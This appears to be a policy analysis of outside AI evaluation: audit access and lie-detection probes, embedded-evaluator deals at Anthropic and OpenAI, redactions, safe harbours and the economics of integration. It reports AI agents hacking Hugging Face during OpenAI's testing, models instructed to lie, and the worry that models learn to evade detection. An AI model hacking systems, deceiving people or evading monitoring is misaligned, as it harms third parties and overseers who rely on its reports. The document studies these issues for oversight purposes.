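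An auditor who controls the test data can need far fewer queries. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers audits in which the model's owner helps to prove a claim about the model's average behaviour. To detect a discrepancy of size g, a black-box auditor needs on the order of 1/g² records from the real population. An auditor who can choose the random numbers that a data generator turns into records needs only about 1/g. For a discrepancy of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 records versus 100, ignoring constant factors.

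In their second audit, Goyal and colleagues looked for cheating by the developer, which could run the model on a different input from the auditor's and report that answer instead. They simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries to each, choosing substitute inputs that reversed the model's answer but kept its confidence about the same.

The measure of detection was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average with full access was about 0.69, which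 includes probes trained on a single query per model. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

Internal access is decisive here mainly when the developer cheats carefully. When the researchers stopped matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. They also assumed that the developer hands over real activations from the wrong input, but a determined developer might fabricate them. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of audit assurance for audits that can rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge that level not yet technically feasible.

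### Lies and exchange rates

The third audit used real language models with open weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. It drew about 5,000 transcripts per model from Liars' Bench, a public dataset in which models label simple statements true or false. In some transcripts, the model had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and mislabeled a statement it otherwise labeled correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

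The table gives the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Plus word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Access to one hidden layer accounts for most of the difference, and a developer could provide that layer without releasing any more of the model's internals. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

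Goyal and colleagues present results like these as level curves, each of which joins the combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, and the slope is the rate at which one replaces the other.

On Mistral, for example, a probe using word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.883. A probe that also used one of the model's hidden layers scored 0.884 with only 180 transcripts. An auditor without access to that layer would therefore need about 17 times as many transcripts to do equally well.

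How well extra transcripts make up for a missing hidden layer depends heavily on the model. On Gemma, it took about 30 transcripts without hidden layers to match one with a layer. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a worse result than 100 with one, so no amount of data in the experiment made up for the missing layer. If a regulator based an access rule on the Mistral results, the rule would be wrong for Qwen.

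These scores also overstate how well the detector works. When the researchers tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one of these tests, models gave wrong answers to users who said they meant harm. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on this test, and more internal access tended to make them worse. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model has been instructed to lie, which would be of little use for detecting a model that lies for some other reason.

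All three audits are simulations, and the first two use classifiers far smaller than any commercial model. A real auditor would rarely have thousands of examples labeled as honest or dishonest. The experiments also leave out access to weights and training data, so they don't measure how much an auditor would gain from fine-tuning the model or searching for hidden triggers. The exchange rates probably won't carry over to a commercial model. The difference between fairness and manipulation is more likely to carry over, because it depends on whether the outputs contain the evidence the auditor needs.

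### What a developer can block

A developer that withholds a model's internals can block most attempts to show that a fault is absent and much of the search for hidden triggers. It can also prevent auditors from checking, in a single exchange, that an answer came from the model on the input they sent. If the model is already on sale, auditors may be able to get around this by sending the same question from an ordinary customer account and comparing the replies, as long as the developer doesn't recognise the account.

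In lie detection, how much an evaluator needs access to a model's hidden layers depends on the model. Without that access, an evaluator would lose a good deal of accuracy on a model like Qwen, but could recover much of the loss on one like Mistral by using more transcripts, if the developer at least supplied word probabilities.

Tests for dormant abilities depend on fine-tuning, which some developers have sold through an API without releasing the weights. A developer can block those tests by not offering evaluators fine-tuning access.

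Fairness audits and many tests of what a model can do, including the hacking test described earlier, need only the model's outputs. A developer can't stop them by withholding the model's internals. To do that, it would have to deny evaluators accounts or close them, withhold the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or limit the number of queries.

A query limit can keep an auditor from establishing a disparity, even if the company never openly refuses access. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. If an auditor sends 400 queries, half for each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is clearly distinguishable from chance. With 100 queries, the standard error is about 10 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on public models may prevent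 statistically significant results.

Some evidence is outside the developer's control. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds usage logs, system prompts and records of what its AI agents did. An evaluator who wants to know how a hospital's assistant behaved last month can ask the hospital or its software supplier for those records, and may learn more from them than by opening a new account with the developer.

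## How developers set the terms of outside evaluation

An outsider who needs more access than a customer account provides has to reach an agreement with the developer. In the 2026 agreements, developers had a say in who did the evaluation, what it covered, which versions of a model the evaluators saw, how long they had and what they could publish.

Outside evaluation became a public issue that summer, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, which covers training as well as finished models and in which Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators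 place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Who gets in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic itself decides who meets these criteria. By October 2026 it had let in six people from METR, was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

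OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations the company chose in November: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before giving them access to unreleased models, but the same check could also be used to keep out a known critic.

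Goodfire's position is the oddest of the four. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The technical work may be excellent, but few people would accept an auditor that the audited company might buy.

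Evaluators often refuse fees to protect their independence. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, which it did with two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it used about $400,000 in credits. Transluce also takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies its computing power, devices and desks. Neither organisation profits from this help, but a small nonprofit would struggle to do the same work without it.

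Developers have also considered restricting whom else an evaluator works for. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described talks about stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. METR had agreements with both companies by mid-November, so any such bar presumably applies to individuals, not whole organisations. It would still burden a small evaluator. Earlier in 2026 METR assessed four developers in a single exercise, which would need many more people if nobody could work on two companies at once.

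### What they may look into

The Hugging Face inquiry covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour during a period that OpenAI set, June 26 to July 13. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of its investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done but had no mandate to judge the company's response. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which METR did not see beforehand and did not have the job of checking.

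OpenAI's November agreements also start from selected topics. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI selected the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Apollo will test four claims, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Transluce will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

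Transluce can ask for more material as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives Transluce some leverage even without a right to the material, because readers will be able to see what OpenAI withheld.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out things an outsider hasn't thought to ask about. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

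OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, noting that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic appear to have wider access. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

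### Which model, and for how long

Evaluators used to receive a model after training, shortly before its release. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this pattern, although METR got more than a customer would. OpenAI gave METR the final model, its full reasoning text, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's safety claims.

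Testing the final model gives an evaluator limited information about how the company trained and used earlier versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally for a long time before releasing them. Apollo was seeking embedded work at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds because the incident happened inside OpenAI's own testing, where a customer could not have seen it.

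In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected various kinds of bad behaviour in the model. If a later model behaves better, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The November agreements partly address this problem by including unfinished models. METR can sample versions saved during training, along with records of the model's behaviour and of the monitoring. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

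Outside evaluators can make only limited use of data if they don't have time to read it. METR's team originally had two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, for two days each time. The first return visit helped clarify how OpenAI had put the data together. On the second, OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps in a draft.

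That made six days in total. The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read them all on site, each person would have had to read about 72 a day. METR instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI raised the limits on how fast the team could use its models, but METR still lists the amount of data among the inquiry's limitations.

Later agreements allow more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot at OpenAI by a team of six. Transluce has six weeks from early December, or about 30 working days before subtracting holidays. Both periods exceed the minimum of 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for testing dangerous capabilities, though assessing a company's whole set of alignment tests is arguably a bigger job. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and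 plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### What they may publish

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". A month later, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One said the companies had also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work.

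The terms varied a good deal over the year, even for the same evaluator.

| Work | What the developer could keep out of the public report |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Anything that depended on non-public information, including conclusions about risk |
| The Hugging Face inquiry (OpenAI) | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry |
| METR's embedded team (Anthropic) | Certain sensitive material, with no veto over conclusions |
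| METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up research (Anthropic) | Any non-public information, though METR could say that redactions had occurred |
| Apollo's pilot (OpenAI) | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce's pilot (OpenAI) | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

METR could not publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI's legal and communications teams had approved it. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions in response to their review. It still warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions, and told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

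In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's restrictions mostly applied to the evidence METR could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quoted passages, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

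OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR says it knew that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admits that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI could therefore influence the report's wording without making threats, because METR already had a reason to keep OpenAI and other developers willing to cooperate.

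In the new pilots at OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this after finding the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

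The limit on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models may matter more. Transluce can study at least one such model, but the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. If the most serious risks arise before release, as Apollo argues, the rule keeps some of the most useful results from the public.

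### The redactions at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic announced that it could not stop METR's embedded team from publishing its conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic kept the power to require redactions, which it described as narrow.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to AP's summary (2026), its main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

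The published terms do not establish that this assessment was the first product of the October arrangement. METR calls it a "high-access assessment" and says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader power than Anthropic had described for the embedded team. The assessment may have had its own agreement, or Anthropic's earlier description may have been about how it meant to use a broad power. Anthropic's heavy redactions in this assessment are therefore weak evidence about how the October terms will work in practice.

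METR's access still let it tell the public something Anthropic had left vague. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

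METR also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had published an unfavourable verdict on part of an earlier Anthropic report, along with an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

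Anthropic evidently lets unfavourable conclusions through, but its redactions limited readers' ability to check them. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers of the November assessment know that METR saw more evidence than it could share, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

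### Secrets and public evidence

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic argues that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training methods are commercially sensitive. Its reason for the November redactions is also partly about safety, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could help every other developer speed up.

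Confidentiality may also let evaluators see more, because a developer that expected everything to become public would probably share less. METR thinks it is valuable that developers can give outsiders technical details without those details spreading further, and considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For example, figures on how much AI speeds up a company's research show the danger, but they also show competitors how far ahead the company is. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

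In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR staff who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, argues in a personal capacity for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's overall verdict depends on difficult judgement calls that other scientists should be able to examine. Cotra adds that published evidence would show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they assess.

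Cotra also wants competitors to read this evidence so that they can copy safety methods that work. How much this conflicts with Anthropic's aim of not helping other developers seems to depend on the subject. A company could explain how it monitors its AI agents without revealing much about how to build a better model, but this would be harder with evidence about the speed of its own research. A single redaction rule for both will probably hide too much about monitoring or reveal too much about research.

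OpenAI also decides which redactions are necessary, even though it has a commercial interest in what is redacted. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is outside the management team, but it is part of the foundation that appoints OpenAI's board.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

In a sharp response to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. A bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers and doesn't need the bank's goodwill to come back the next day.

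Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face stricter rules, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

METR published unfavourable verdicts on Anthropic twice in 2026, and Anthropic expanded METR's access between the two. The record so far therefore suggests that METR does not simply tell developers what they want to hear. But these cases don't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major product launch. METR's footnote in the Hugging Face report suggests that the risk of losing access can affect an evaluator while it still has access.

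Publicity gives evaluators some protection, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both made public promises and either would attract criticism if it expelled an evaluator after an unfavourable report. Both have signed or acknowledged commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But a company could keep that pledge and still replace an evaluator or narrow the scope of the next agreement. Only a right to access that did not depend on the developer's consent would remove this pressure on evaluators.

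### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer. They test models through ordinary accounts and, like the hacking testers described earlier, risk losing those accounts for breaking the terms of service. The image-generation company Midjourney, for example, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its software reproduced images from films.

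Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They argued that companies' own programmes for researchers were a poor substitute for independent access because they reached too few people and gave the company too much influence. They proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that followed agreed rules on disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To prevent misuse, a university or another trusted body could vet the researchers, so that the developer would not choose who evaluated its systems.

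These protections would let more people run tests that need only prompts and replies, and publish the results without asking permission. They would not give those people any of the deeper access that embedded evaluators get.

The proposal has made limited progress in law. In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption would not change, so a researcher with an exemption could still have lost their account.

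Longpre, Klyman and colleagues returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing more from computer security. Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward, and promised not to sue those who follow the rules. The paper calls on AI developers to do the same for a much wider range of flaws. It also proposes a standard reporting form and a way to share reports with other companies, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another's.

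In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting schemes for its clients, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. The statement protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that choose to adopt it.

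## Whether integration itself reduces evaluators' access

Any developer can deny evaluators access to its model, whether or not it owns a cloud or chips. Owning other layers of the stack affects oversight only if it changes what the developer gains or loses by granting access, or if it removes another party that might have checked the model.

### When turning an evaluator away pays

The switching calculation doesn't cover evaluators, who have no customers to win. A developer that cares only about profit will refuse an evaluator when

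(chance of a bad finding × loss it causes) + (chance of a leak × loss it causes) > value of the credibility gained.

An outside evaluation hurts a developer mainly when it reveals faults the public would not otherwise have heard about. If users would have found a fault within a week, the evaluator adds little to the developer's loss, and an early warning might even save the developer money. An outside test also gives the developer credibility, which is worth whatever extra sales or lighter regulation it brings.

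Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from selling access to its model, and a test by a respected evaluator would bring in another $2 million. There is a 10% chance that the evaluator publishes findings that cost the developer $10 million, and a 1% chance of a leak that costs $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million from the findings plus $0.5 million from leaks, which is less than the $2 million gain, so the developer gives the evaluator access.

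Now suppose the developer also owns businesses that use the same model and earn $900 million a year. A 10% chance of a bad finding that cuts those earnings by 5% adds $4.5 million to the expected loss. How much the credibility from a good test would add to earnings depends on what the businesses sell. If they run a social network, a good test might raise earnings by only 0.2%, or $1.8 million, because few people choose a social network for the safety of the model inside it. If they sell cloud services to banks and hospitals, which are more likely to want outside assurance, a good test might raise earnings by 1%, or $9 million.

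| Developer | Credibility gained | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells only its model | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | Admits the evaluator |
| Also owns a social network | $3.8 million | $6.0 million | Refuses |
| Also sells cloud services to businesses | $11.0 million | $6.0 million | Admits the evaluator |

The figures are invented, but integration raises both sides of the inequality, and either side can end up larger. The leak term may also grow, because evaluators working inside an integrated firm could come across its plans for chips or data centres.

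Some evidence suggests that the type of customer a developer sells to affects how open it is to outsiders. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM came first with 95, although it also runs its own cloud. Disclosing information is different from giving evaluators access, but both help outsiders check a company's claims.

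### What buyers make of silence

A developer can lose credibility by refusing an evaluator. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as bad news.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it. If nobody publishes, buyers assume every developer scores about 50, so those above 50 gain by publishing. The developers that haven't published now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. If the argument held for AI, developers would invite evaluators in without a law requiring it.

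The argument weakens if developers lose something by publishing. Suppose each developer loses the equivalent of 10 points from an evaluation, in staff time or leaked secrets. A developer that scores 20 would be left with 10 points, the same as if it had stayed silent, because buyers credit silent developers with the average score between 0 and 20. Developers that score below 20, the lowest fifth, would do worse by publishing and will stay silent.

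Buyers also have to notice that an evaluation is missing and know why. METR didn't directly evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and a longer collaboration already under way. A buyer who took the missing evaluation as a sign that the model was dangerous would have been wrong.

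In its early-2026 industry assessment, METR let companies withdraw without public notice until they had approved the use of their non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. Both choices probably made it easier to recruit companies, but they also removed the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom's argument relies on.

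Another difficulty is that a developer may not know what an evaluator will find, so a cautious company with a fairly safe model might refuse access because it dislikes the risk. Buyers may also not care much about evaluation. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so customers have little reason to pay more for a model that evaluators have tested for that danger.

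Disclosure by AI companies has not risen as the theory predicts. Wan and colleagues' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. They changed many of the indicators, which may account for part of the drop, but some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

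Integration could reduce the pressure on a company to disclose who tested its model. A company that adds its model to its own email service or social network already has the users, and most of them will never ask who tested it. A developer that has to compete for each business customer will probably be asked more often. Neither index measures this effect directly.

### Who pays for the computing power

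Evaluators need permission and computing power, and developers often supply the computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's programme for outside researchers usually gives $1,000 in credits, and OpenAI's gives up to $1,000. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about 400 times as much. Google DeepMind runs a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and may also give researchers access to the company's models and research infrastructure.

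An evaluator that uses a Google grant to test Gemini on Google's cloud depends on one company for model access, funding and computing power. A developer without a cloud business could withdraw only the model access and funding.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of dependence in twelve African evaluation projects. They distinguished control over a test's design from control over its resources, which were computing power, data, funding and access to models. They counted projects with philanthropic grants as controlling their own resources, but projects using a provider's credits as having only partial control, because the provider could withdraw the credits. Projects that controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence.

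That result follows partly from the definitions, since an evaluator that could lose its computing power for publishing an unwelcome finding can't count as fully independent. But Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work among governments. In three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing for one of the tests, but there is no record that it ran a model.

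### Cloud companies as a check

A cloud company separate from the AI developer could do some checking of its own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of their largest customers' computing use, verify what those customers tell regulators and cut off customers who break the rules.

A cloud company could fairly easily check part of what a developer reports, the amount of computation used in training, because it bills for its chips and already knows how many a customer rents and for how long. Suppose a developer runs 40,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 34% of capacity. The total is about 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. If the developer reported half that amount, the cloud company could ask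 why.

The same records can't show whether a developer ran a safety test. The cloud company would need the customer's code and data to check that, and it normally won't look at them without permission. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware in newer chips will let customers prove that they ran a particular test without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

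A cloud company is a weaker check on an AI developer when the two are the same firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both businesses profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, and possibly rules to keep the two businesses sufficiently independent.

A cloud partner may well know more about a developer than an outside evaluator does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cloud partners could get intellectual property related to the developers' leading models, along with performance and financial data. The agreements might also let the companies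 place engineers inside one another's businesses. The FTC anonymized some details to protect confidential information, so readers can't always tell which partnership had which terms. The documents date from before October 2024, and some of the terms have since changed.

It is less certain that a cloud partner would act on what it knows. Suppose it discovers that a developer has understated the size of a training run. Suppose also that reporting this would delay a release, which would cost the cloud company $100 million in hosting profit and the developer $500 million. A cloud company with no shares in the developer loses $100 million by reporting. One with a 14.6% stake, like Amazon's in Anthropic, loses $173 million, and one that owns the developer outright loses $600 million.

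Even a supplier that is separate from the developer has a strong reason to keep quiet. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon and Google a combined total of more than $230 billion, and few suppliers would want to upset a customer of that size. A legal duty to report, backed by a large enough fine, could overcome that reluctance, but the fine would have to be larger for a firm that owns the developer.

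Integration can also give a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft a reason to expose faults in rivals' models, because some customers might then switch to its own. But developers would be more reluctant to rent computing power from a company that did this, so it would probably happen rarely, if ever.

### Ways round the bottleneck

An evaluator who can download a model's weights can test it without the developer's permission or cloud. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have all published the weights of leading models, and the Future of Life Institute describes such releases as "de facto deep access". DeepSeek also publishes versions saved partway through training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Running it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but the evaluator can rent them from any cloud company.

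Companies that publish weights may still disclose little else. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F overall, and Z.ai a D-. Among developers that publish weights, Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Evaluators have more ways to access a closed model when several clouds sell it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, so an evaluator who loses an account with one can try another, although Anthropic may still object to the testing. These accounts give access only to the version on sale.

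Smaller cloud companies may also become more useful to evaluators. Meyers and Bourreau expected them to gain as work shifts from training huge models to adapting and running existing ones. But in June 2025, the three largest cloud companies appeared to be winning an even larger share of AI developers' business than of cloud business overall.

Developers can at any time stop releasing the weights that give evaluators access to their models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of its newer model, Muse Spark. It owned data centres, models and applications throughout, so its degree of integration doesn't explain the change.

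### Seven firms compared

The Future of Life Institute's evidence on five of the seven firms below runs to June 3, 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their embedded evaluators. The table describes pre-release tests of each firm's leading model, except in the last two columns, which cover rewards for outsiders who report faults and participation in METR's industry assessment.

| Firm and number of layers | Named outside testers | Deepest access recorded | Publication | Bug-bounty terms | METR assessment |
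|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (4) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Google writes the summary | Researcher chooses when to disclose, with notice | Yes |
| Meta (4) | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | "Helpful-only" model | Not specified | Safe harbour for those who follow all the rules; privacy and security faults only | Yes |
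| Microsoft (4) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Amazon (4) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| xAI (3) | None specified | Not specified | Not specified | Excludes model behaviour | No |
| OpenAI (2) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes, others | "Helpful-only" model, with reasoning text on request | Needs approval for pre-release results | Findings confidential | Yes |
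| Anthropic (2) | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release model with full reasoning text | After company review | Private programme, confidential | Yes |

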